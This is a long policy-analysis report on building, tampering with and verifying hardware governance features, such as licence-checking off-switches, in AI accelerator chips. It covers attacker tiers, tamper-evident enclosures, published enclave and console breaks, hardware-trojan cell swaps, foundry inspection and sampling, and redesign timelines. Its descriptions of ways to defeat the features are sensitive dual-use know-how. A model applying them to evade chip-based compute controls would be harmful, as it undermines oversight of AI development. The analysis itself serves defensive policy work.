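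Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing key. With a separate key for each batch of 10,000 chips, one stolen key would unlock only 1 percent of a million chips. This limits the damage only if the issuer stores the keys separately, because a thief could otherwise steal all 100 at once.

A design flaw can have the same effect as a stolen key. For example, if the designer leaves a route through the chip without a security block, a programmer could write software that uses only that route. The first person to find the route might spend a lot of time and money, but everyone else would just need a copy of the software. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and making sure that every route passes through several blocks.

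The drawback of putting the feature on the masks is that any mistake in it appears in every copy of the die. A manufacturer can correct firmware with an update, but can't change a faulty circuit in chips already in use. The mixture of block types described earlier reduces this risk, but it wouldn't help if a block were missing.

### Which attackers should the feature stop?

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as something that a chip either is or isn't, and divides the likely attackers into three tiers.

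Tier 1 consists of companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They would mostly look for weak firmware checks or disguise their workloads, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can deal with this in principle. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit a company's scheme to a few trusted employees, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

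Tier 2 covers well-funded non-state groups operating from countries that tolerate them. Physical attacks become realistic at this tier, partly because some of the equipment is commercially available, but Ansari expects these groups to attack selected chips rather than process chips on an industrial scale. Petrie's billion-dollar project would be at the top of this tier.

Tier 3 consists of states with their own semiconductor laboratories. They can edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips. Ansari worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture.

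Petrie and Aarne are less reassuring about states. They think a government openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the problem, and could then systematically disable the feature on many accelerators. Under the formula, both views could be right about different designs. Ansari's view seems reasonable for the off-switch, as long as edits are slow or unreliable, but it is harder to accept for a guarantee processor, which Ansari describes as a single point of failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers, still lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

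#### Is 40,000 transistors enough?

Ansari also doubts that a security block of 40,000 transistors leaves room for protection against physical attack. Petrie's figure covers little more than the circuit that checks signatures. Smartcards and payment terminals have extra circuitry to detect interference and to hide the traces that secret calculations leave in a chip's power use. Ansari points out that such protection takes space, power and design effort, which the off-switch proposal largely leaves out.

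This criticism of the number is fair, but it may be less damaging to the design, because the main type of block stores no secret that its power use could reveal. The backup blocks with secret keys would need protection against that leak, and every type of block would need some way to detect interference, which Petrie recommends but doesn't include in the count.

If protection made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would contain 2 billion transistors, or 2.5 percent of the number in an H100. That overhead would be noticeable but wouldn't rule out the idea, and a designer could reduce it by using fewer blocks.

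### When is an enclosure enough?

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter. Tamper-evident hardware shows signs if someone has altered it, and tamper-responsive hardware disables itself or erases its keys when it detects an attack. The die itself can resist tampering, but revealing or responding to tampering usually requires sensors or an enclosure around the die.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient when inspectors can visit the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. The technology can be quite simple. Inspectors of nuclear material use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centres already have cameras. An attacker can apparently defeat some of the older seals, but would find it much harder to do so unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators.

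Scale also helps the inspector. Suppose an owner has altered 10,000 of a million chips. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip, provided the alteration is visible. The owner could hide altered chips and report them as lost, so the rules would also need to limit how many chips may go missing.

Ansari recommends tamper evidence as the standard for defending against states, and compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs of cheating but can't physically prevent it. Chips that show signs of tampering would give other governments a chance to respond before the cheating had gone far.

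None of this stops an owner who doesn't mind getting caught. A thief won't let inspectors in, and neither will a government that has publicly left the agreement. For these cases Petrie and Aarne want the hardware to respond by itself. One common way to detect tampering is to build a fine mesh of conductors into the enclosure wall. Breaking the mesh changes its electrical properties, and battery-powered sensors detect the change even if the main power is off.

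The right response to a detected intrusion depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects data, erasing the data and keys is enough, as long as someone also learns about the attack and stops trusting the machine. If the aim is to prevent future use, the system has to disable the accelerator permanently before the intruder can get to the governance feature. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a capacitor to send a destructive voltage into the chip, and a third party could add the capacitor to existing hardware. Another option is to scatter thousands or millions of antifuses across the die and trigger them all, but the chip's designer has to include them from the start. Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, which would destroy part of the chip with heat.

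An enclosure can also work without a battery. A cryptographic key can be derived from small, unpredictable variations in the mesh, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. If this key decrypts the firmware, an attack that damages the mesh makes the accelerator useless. But reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. As with a stolen signing key, a single leak also affects every chip, because an attacker who obtains the decrypted firmware once can run it on all of them. Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

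#### Heat and repairs

The best commercial enclosures protect small cryptographic modules. In April 2025, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such modules. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

An accelerator is much harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping tools out.

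Repairs are another problem, because for security nobody should be able to open an enclosure once it is closed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Spread evenly, this is roughly one interruption a month for every 72 accelerators. Not every interruption requires a technician to open the machine, but a sealed 72-chip rack would probably need spare accelerators inside it. Smaller enclosures limit the loss from each failure and the number of chips an intruder gets by opening one. But they have to fit each model of accelerator more closely, so they take longer to develop.

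Designers do not always have to choose between the die and an enclosure, because an enclosure can also protect features on the die. Petrie lists enclosures among the defences for the off-switch. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor on the die to have a chip-sized enclosure, perhaps with a larger one around it, to keep tools away. Ansari adds that an enclosure suits the guarantee processor better than the security blocks, because one hardened boundary can hold all the processor's protection, while the security blocks are spread over the whole chip.

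Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, and that the cost of doing so for each additional device is hard to estimate. That cost is the formula's most important input.

### How well have secure chips held up?

The closest commercial analogue to an off-switch is copy protection, because in both cases the device's owner is also the attacker. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, numerous attempts to get past the protections on Microsoft's console failed for more than a decade.

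In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the Xbox One's main chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes it as the first to compromise the boot ROM, the permanent code that runs when the console starts. TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't patch the vulnerability, but the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown considers it impractical for widespread use.

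Twelve years is more than twice the five years that Petrie assumes in the licence calculations for the off-switch. But the comparison makes the die look harder to tamper with than it is, because a games console is worth a few hundred dollars and nobody has set up a billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 of them.

Confidential computing has a much worse record. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of server processors known as trusted execution environments, or enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections, including some that were fully updated. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies partly on the server's processor, and let someone run AI workloads without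 its protection.

The attack also appears to take only three minutes per machine, according to a report that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. At that rate, attacking 10,000 servers would take 500 hours, compared with 95 machine-years in the off-switch example. The attack requires control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has. Two slightly earlier related attacks, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on processors that use the older DDR4 memory.

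Chip companies can reply that they never promised to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Nvidia's threat model does exclude such attacks. Schneier answers that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. His point seems clearly right for a governance feature, which has to restrain the person who has physical access.

TEE.fail exploited the connection between the processor and its separate memory, which is outside the die. This supports Petrie and Aarne's ranking, since a security block that keeps its checks inside the die has no such connection to attack. A guarantee processor that reads the accelerator's memory could still be vulnerable through that connection.

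But being on the die doesn't prevent design mistakes, even by AMD, one of the most experienced chip companies. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* reports that researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software. The processor derives the keys that prove its identity from this secret, which is stored in fuses on the chip. An attacker with a software method needs no laboratory, so the cost per chip is close to zero. A shared flaw like this would defeat the scale argument.

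Intel's SGX enclaves have also had several serious vulnerabilities since their launch in 2015. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX for copy protection on single-user desktop computers, and cloud providers then considered it for machines that many customers share. Something similar could happen if a regulator takes a security feature that Nvidia built to protect cloud customers and uses it to restrain the chips' owners.

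The off-switch only checks one signature and counts down, so it is much easier to examine for mistakes than a modern server processor. The guarantee processor is more exposed to this kind of failure because it runs software and has to accept new rules after the chip leaves the factory.

### Would software or firmware do?

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, argues that software or firmware may serve many of the same purposes as new hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* is compatible with this view. It counts some firmware and driver updates as hardware-enabled mechanisms, because they can build on security features that chips already have.

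For example, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that records how a developer trained a model. The processor and accelerator use built-in security keys to sign a record of the software and data the developer loaded, which an auditor can check later. A developer that wants to prove something about its own training has little reason to tamper with its chips in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to cheat.

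A signed record of what a developer ran can't stop the developer from running something else without a record. Firmware can refuse to run the chip without a licence, but it depends on a few checks that an owner with a laboratory can concentrate on defeating. This is why Petrie moved the licence check into the die. Ansari adds that RAND's researchers found that the H100's existing security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

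Heim's argument seems right for most of what governments are likely to ask of AI companies in the near future. Software is also easier to correct, which matters a lot because many of the failures above came from design mistakes. The case for putting governance features in the die is strongest when an owner has thousands of chips, a good laboratory and no inspectors, and wants to keep computing after its permission has expired. Such an owner could be a group that stole a cluster or a country that abandoned a treaty.

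For agreements between countries that still admit inspectors, Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with software and making up for its weaknesses while better hardware is being developed. Tamper-evident seals would make physical attacks riskier, extra sensors could check the software's reports, and intelligence agencies could look for attempts to cheat.

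## Who must cooperate to put the feature in, and can anyone check that it is there?

Putting a governance feature in the logic die requires cooperation from several organisations, most of which have little commercial reason to want it. The accelerator's designer matters most. Petrie and Aarne expect trade secrets to cause difficulties, presumably because anyone who helps build or check the feature learns about the rest of the chip. CNAS considers Nvidia, Intel and AMD the best placed to develop such features because they have the staff and the technology, and suggests rewarding them by exempting chips with these features from new export restrictions. The exemption would give Huawei no incentive, since it doesn't need American permission to sell its chips.

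| Who | What they would have to do | How they could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designer | Put the feature on the paths that data must take; show auditors the layout | Leave a path without it |
| Suppliers of circuit blocks | Provide the certified block; vouch for their other blocks | Hide a way round the feature in another block |
| Foundry | Refuse layouts that lack the feature; open its mask and wafer records | Print a second version, or extra wafers |
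| Test and packaging contractors | Load any secret keys; account for every die | Leak the keys, or swap dies |
| Holders of the signing keys | Issue usage licences on time | Withhold licences, or lose the keys |

Each of these parties also answers to a government. For an Nvidia chip made by TSMC, the main ones are the United States and Taiwan. American export rules already apply to some foreign companies that use American tools, so the United States could perhaps force the feature on TSMC without Taiwan's help. It would still need Taiwan's permission to send inspectors into the plants.

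Once the chips are in use, the holder of the signing keys has the most power. Petrie leaves open whether this should be a domestic regulator or a group of countries. Suppose the United States and China each held a key. If every licence needed both signatures, either country could shut down the other's accelerators by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips without the other's consent. Petrie also worries about someone destroying the keys, which would permanently disable every chip, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Licences should last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or even deliver new licences by hand.

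### Why a foundry can break the feature more easily than add it

A foundry that tried to add thousands of security blocks to a customer's finished layout would have to redo much of the design. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that even a saboteur has to limit changes to a finished layout, because too many could stop the chip from working.

Small additions are possible, though. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three attackers looked for ways to insert malicious circuits. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

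Sabotage can take even less than that. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered the layout of a small processor so that it gave every program full privileges. In the 28-nanometre version, they had to replace only two cells (small ready-made circuits, such as single gates). They made the change without moving any wires, though they didn't manufacture the chip.

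So if foundries are to refuse chips without the feature, someone also has to check the foundries.

### Checking the layout

The first check would come before the foundry makes any masks. A regulator could certify the layout of a security block, and software could then search each accelerator layout for exact copies of that block. A layout file is essentially a list of shapes and coordinates, so this search should be easy.

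Telling whether the blocks do anything is harder. A designer could put 10,000 perfect copies in a corner of the die without connecting them to anything important. To catch this, an auditor would have to reconstruct the circuit from the shapes and trace its paths, probably with the designer's help.

Some of Petrie's defences against tampering make it harder to search for copies. If the designer mixes the security transistors with the useful ones, or lays out the same block in several ways, the software has no single pattern to look for. A regulator could certify a dozen variants, but could hardly certify in advance a block blended into the surrounding logic.

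The auditors would also see some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security. Even on those terms, it is hard to imagine the US government letting Chinese experts study Nvidia's next accelerator, or the Chinese government letting American experts study Huawei's.

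Once the auditors have approved a layout, nobody should be able to change it on its way to the mask shop. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated file transfers, strict limits on access and a log of every change. These precautions are cheap, but they stop an outsider or a single dishonest employee more easily than they stop a cheating foundry.

### Masks and wafers

A dishonest foundry could use a separate mask to disable a governance feature in only some of the chips in a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* describes how a foundry could add a malicious circuit this way. Inspectors would therefore need a register of masks, and would have to compare each mask with the approved layout and make sure that the foundry used no others.

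Petrie's plan for separate signing keys adds to this work. With a new hardwired key for every 10,000 chips, a run of a million chips needs 100 versions of at least one mask. The inspectors would have to check all of them, and someone could more easily slip in a bad one.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) go further in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They would lock manufacturing equipment to a single approved design, so that making anything else would require permission from an international body. The paper, a companion to their technical report, is mostly about separate guarantee processors, which a dedicated plant could make. Locking the machines seems much less practical at a foundry like TSMC, which makes thousands of different products.

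Counting wafers can show whether a foundry has made more chips than it declares. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an Nvidia H100, so 10,000 undeclared accelerators would take about 170 wafers even if every die worked. The foundry would have trouble hiding whole wafers, but it could report good dies as scrap. Most wafers have some defective dies, and the foundry knows best how many. If it printed a million dies and overstated the share of defective ones by one percentage point, it would have 10,000 undeclared working chips. Aarne and Petrie want someone to destroy failed devices in a way that others can verify, and this rule would have to cover rejected dies too.

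Packaging gives inspectors a second chance to count chips, because an accelerator die isn't much use until it is connected to memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading accelerators, and that no alternative has comparable scale or yield. Packaged accelerators are also easy to recognise, so inspectors could leave phone chips alone. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary from If Anyone Builds It, mentions accelerators' large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

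### Inspectors in the fab

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check whether a fab builds in the agreed on-chip measures, whether it has the capacity it claims, and whether it makes or distributes chips without permission. The inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which is a manageable number to inspect.

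Scher and Thiergart's estimate assumes worldwide political will comparable to the American response to 9/11. With that much support, a year seems reasonable for setting up cameras and stocktaking. Checking for the on-chip measures would probably take longer to arrange, because wafers travel through a modern fab in closed containers and nobody can tell by looking at a wafer whether it has working security blocks. Scher and Thiergart list this check as a separate mechanism, in which inspectors evaluate the chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them.

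Aarne and Petrie also propose that each major bloc have a representative on site at all times and that the fab's employees go through background checks. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test facilities, and each customer would get as random a mixture as possible, so that an attacker who had compromised one batch couldn't count on buying it. Intelligence agencies would try to break the system and would earn rewards if they succeeded.

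They argue that even an imperfect version of these measures would probably make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. This is plausible for a plant that makes one simple chip under international supervision, but the staff and machines that make accelerators also serve hundreds of customers who never agreed to any inspection.

### Looking inside finished chips

Testers can easily detect a missing off-switch by turning the chip on without a licence and seeing if it works. Manufacturers already test every chip electrically, so this should add little cost. But a saboteur could leave the feature working normally until the chip receives a secret sequence of data. Dorschel and colleagues warn that a rare enough trigger can escape any realistic amount of testing.

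The alternative is to take the chip apart and compare it with the layout. The best public test of this was a contest that Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, held with four real chips. A red team arranged for ten cells on each chip to differ from the design file. Four were extra cells in places where the file showed only filler, and the other six were replacements. A blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared the pictures with the file. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

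| Process | Area | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three changes it missed were all replacements on the 28-nanometre chip.

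Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same pictures by comparing the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. At 28 nanometres, false alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91. But at 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright spots in the pictures for connections.

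The red team had chosen its changes at random, and a real saboteur would choose more carefully. In the 28-nanometre cell library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that have the same pattern of connections but give opposite outputs. Their attack on the small processor used swaps of this type, and a similar swap in a security block might turn "licence invalid" into "licence valid". They expect the problem to get worse in more advanced processes, though the 28-nanometre chip was the most advanced they had.

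The designer can fix this by avoiding the lookalike cells, so that any swap becomes visible. For the 28-nanometre processor, this increased the area by only 0.013 percent and the power use by 0.022 percent. A regulator could reasonably require it for every certified block.

It wouldn't help against a foundry that changes the doping (the added impurities that determine how a transistor behaves) but leaves all the shapes unchanged. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole die.

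#### From test chips to accelerators

An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres, hundreds of times the area of the test chips. Imaging the 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre, and at that speed one microscope would need three and a half years for a single H100. The H100's features are also smaller, so the images would have to be sharper. If the die had a billion cells, the original method's error rate at 28 nanometres would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

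Inspectors could save time by photographing only the security blocks. If these take up 0.5 percent of the die, they would need to photograph about 4 square millimetres, which would take about six days. But they would miss a new path around the blocks. Both teams also looked only at the layer with the cells, so their method wouldn't show a wire rerouted in the layers above.

Methods that leave the chip intact aren't yet a good substitute. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging at this scale has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail.

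### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Since this kind of imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can only examine a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are bad and the inspectors choose *n* at random from a large supply, the chance that they pick at least one bad chip is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1 percent of the chips are bad, as in the earlier data-centre example, inspectors who sample 299 chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip. If only 0.1 percent are bad, they need to sample 2,995 chips for the same chance. Taking apart a handful of chips is close to useless, because with 1 percent bad, a sample of five finds a bad one only 5 percent of the time.

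The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If imaging reveals the alteration only half the time, they need 598 chips instead of 299. If their microscope cannot show the alteration at all, they will not find it however many chips they sample.

At the speeds above, imaging 299 whole H100s would take more than 1,000 microscope-years. Imaging only their security blocks would take about five, so 20 microscopes could finish in roughly three months. That would be expensive but feasible under a serious international agreement.

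Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 devices and using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. (Their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of picking none, but they use the result correctly.) With 10,000 compromised devices, the scale that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent, the chance of including at least one is above 99.99 percent. Sampling is therefore a good defence against large-scale cheating, provided the imaging works.

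Sampling cannot catch chips that the inspectors never get to choose from. Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 accelerators without the feature and ships them secretly. Every chip in the inspectors' warehouse still has the feature, so a sample of any size will be clean. Something like this seems to happen with cheaper products. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) mentions a study of memory cards that all carried the same Kingston label but contained very different chips. The study gives "ghost runs", meaning production off the books, as a suspected cause. Only the wafer and packaging counts, or an informant, would reveal a ghost run of accelerators.

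*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence. This seems right, especially as wafer counts can't detect a sabotaged die and imaging can't detect a missing one.

Even a perfect match between chip and layout proves only that the foundry manufactured the layout it received. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assumed that the original design was harmless. An international agreement can't rest on that assumption, because a government might put pressure on its own chip designers.

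### Could the feature hide a backdoor?

A buyer may instead worry that the feature does more than it should. The usual precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. The cipher was secret, so outsiders could not check it properly. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption, and within a few years the government dropped the plan.

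CNAS contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that also restricts what people can run on their devices. It argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no secret monitoring. But Apple's customers chose to buy a product with the module, and a government mandate would take away some of that choice.

The off-switch is less intrusive than Clipper in one respect, because its main design gives nobody a key to the owner's data. But its blocks sit in the chip's data paths, and Petrie says they must not leak data, manipulate computations or stop lawful use. Leaks would be difficult to rule out, because each block regularly sends out a random 128-bit number, and an outsider can't tell a random number from encrypted stolen data. Two such numbers are enough to carry a 256-bit encryption key. The backup design that uses a block's ID and licence count avoids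 this problem, since the owner can predict every number and check that nothing else is leaving. However, that design has the antifuse weakness described earlier.

Aarne and Petrie give two examples of how subtle a backdoor can be. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, which the main security block must also do. Aarne and Petrie think such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in physical defences, because the science is less mature than cryptography.

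A chip company can lose sales over these suspicions even if they are wrong. CSIS warns that foreign buyers may turn to suppliers in countries such as France, Germany or Israel if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. It cites the controversy in China over Nvidia's H20 as an early example.

#### Open designs and duplicate processors

The most common proposal is to publish the design. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes chips that log their own use. It recommends open-source roots of trust, so that countries that don't trust the designer can examine the part the logs depend on. Aarne and Petrie point to two open-source hardware projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, and note that governments or philanthropists could easily give such projects more money. They also think chips developed patiently and openly would be more secure than chips from companies rushing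 to release a product before their competitors.

For very suspicious governments, Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the feature jointly from scratch, with a written justification for every choice. If that fails, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. In their example, the cost might rise from 5 percent to 10 percent of the accelerator's price. Both sides would still need to trust whatever compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting it inside several enclosures from different blocs.

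Two processors could come from different fabs only if they were on separate dies, because one foundry prints everything on a logic die. This is a serious disadvantage of putting both on one die for countries that don't trust each other's manufacturers.

#### The conflict between security and inspection

Publishing a block's design also doesn't show how the rest of the chip uses it. For a guarantee processor in its own area of the die, auditors might need to see only that area and its connections. For the off-switch, they have to follow the data paths through the whole accelerator, because its security comes from where its blocks are placed. The deep integration that protects the off-switch from an owner with a laboratory therefore means the designer must reveal much more of the chip's design to auditors.

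Tamper protection causes a similar conflict. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* proposes letting users inspect their own chips by looking through the silicon with infrared light. It notes that when a vendor doesn't trust the user, as with the secure enclave in an iPhone, tamper resistance takes priority over ease of inspection. A governance feature needs both tamper resistance and easy inspection, because its makers don't trust the owner and the owner may not trust them. An opaque enclosure that keeps an attacker's tools away from the die also blocks the inspector's camera.

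One way to avoid the problem is to do without a chip that everyone trusts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that cleans up the data going in and out of a group of AI machines and records a fingerprint of it. Optical splitters copy the signals between the gateway's parts, so each side can watch the components it doesn't trust. This design removes the need for most of the manufacturing checks above, but it works only while the machines stay behind the gateway, so it couldn't replace an off-switch in a stolen chip.

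## Why can the feature not be added to existing chips, and how long until they are replaced?

Inspectors at a fab can check only the chips it makes after inspections begin. Companies already own millions of accelerators without a governance feature, and foundries keep making more from layouts that engineers finished years ago. How hard it is to add the feature depends on whether a chip has already reached the customer, is in production, or is still being designed.

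### Chips already sold

New circuits can't be added to a finished die because its transistors are formed in the silicon itself, under a dozen or more layers of wiring. A laboratory can cut or join individual wires, which is how an attacker might disable a security block, but nobody can add the 9,000 or so gates of a new block. Petrie and Aarne count this among the main drawbacks of integrated hardware.

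The research institute Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with 2.5 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.5. Total capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, which suggests roughly 40 million by the end of 2026.

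### Designs already in production

Changing a design after tape-out requires new masks, and a full set for a leading-edge process costs tens of millions of dollars by most accounts. That is small compared with sales of a leading chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $23 billion worth of a single model, the B300, in the third quarter of 2025.

The delay would cost much more than the masks. Engineers would have to fit the security blocks into a crowded layout, repeat the timing analysis and simulations for the whole chip, then wait months for new wafers and test them. They could skip little of this work, because a faulty block might shut down a customer's chip for no reason. Even a modest change takes time. Nvidia told investors in August 2024 that it had changed a mask for its Blackwell GPU to get more working dies, and large-scale production had to wait until the end of that year.

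Designers can fix small mistakes more quickly by using spare gates, which they scatter across the die unconnected. If a fault turns up later, they can connect some of these gates by changing only the wiring layers. They can then reuse many of the masks, and the foundry can apply the fix to wafers that already have their transistors.

This wouldn't work for thousands of security blocks. Each block needs about 9,000 gates close to the data path it controls, so 10,000 blocks would need 90 million gates. Even if a die had that many spare gates, they would be in the wrong places, and the long wires needed to reach them would slow down the chip's busiest paths. A wiring change might do something more limited, such as letting one of the chip's existing management processors cut off a vital signal when it finds no valid licence. That would take few gates, but it would bring back the single weak point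 that the off-switch is meant to avoid.

A rule that covers only new designs would let chipmakers keep selling old ones for a long time. Nvidia first sold the H100 in 2022, and the H200 uses the same logic die with better memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by late October 2025. Nvidia sold almost a third of them in or after the quarter when their successor, Blackwell, arrived. If a law had required the feature only in designs that taped out after the H100's launch, all 4.3 million would have been exempt.

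*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article on hardware governance, distinguishes between banning the development of chips without the feature and banning their production. A ban on production would work faster, but if it took effect before the redesigned chips were ready, nobody could buy a leading accelerator in the meantime. A government would probably choose this only in an emergency.

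Nvidia's Rubin generation will probably be the next large group of chips without the feature. Nearly all of these chips are still to come. Nvidia has started shipping them, but Epoch AI notes that the company had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

### Designs still in progress

Adding the feature is cheapest before the designer has settled the chip's layout. Even then, Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. They call this rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, although some of their sources say a major architecture change takes three years from design to rollout.

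Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* If each one takes three years to develop, the company must be working on two or three at a time. If Nvidia agreed in December 2026 to include security blocks, and its engineers could only add them at the start of a design, the first chips with the feature would appear around the end of 2029. Any generation released in 2027 or 2028 would lack it. Fitting the blocks into a half-finished design could save a year or two, but the engineers would have to redo some of their work and might miss the launch date.

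Other designers would need to do the same work for their own chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total AI computing power in Epoch AI's data, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes that approaches requiring major changes to accelerators look less promising for this reason. It also notes that each year of delay adds to the number of chips without the feature, which are harder to govern.

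### Estimates of the whole delay

Redesign is only the first part of the wait. The new chips then have to outnumber the old ones, or at least make them unimportant. Several authors have estimated both parts:

| Source | Development | Replacement of older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| CNAS, with the deployment time that Ansari credits to it | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
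| Scher and Thiergart | Not separated | Not separated | 2–5 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

The totals measure slightly different things. Petrie and Aarne estimate the time until chips without the feature stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI models, while Scher and Thiergart estimate the time until chips with stronger security saturate the stock of computing power. The highest estimate is for mechanisms that can withstand attacks by states, and is based on the assumption that all the chips in major data centres have to be replaced.

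All these estimates count from the start of serious work. If chip companies had started when CNAS published its estimate in January 2024, the hardware would have been ready between the middle of 2025 and the beginning of 2028. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that work on flexHEG (the guarantee-processor system) stalled after receiving about $4 million in late 2024 and that no flexHEG projects are active. If work started in December 2026, Petrie and Aarne's range would put completion between August 2030 and late 2034. A circuit in the die will therefore miss their target of 2027, which they chose so that the system could go into the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

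#### Where do the 2.7 and 3.9 years come from?

Petrie and Aarne attribute the replacement time to Epoch AI and count it from the launch of the new generation. The two numbers match the medians in Epoch AI's analysis of how long chips remain in use for training frontier models, but Epoch AI counts from the release of the old chip.

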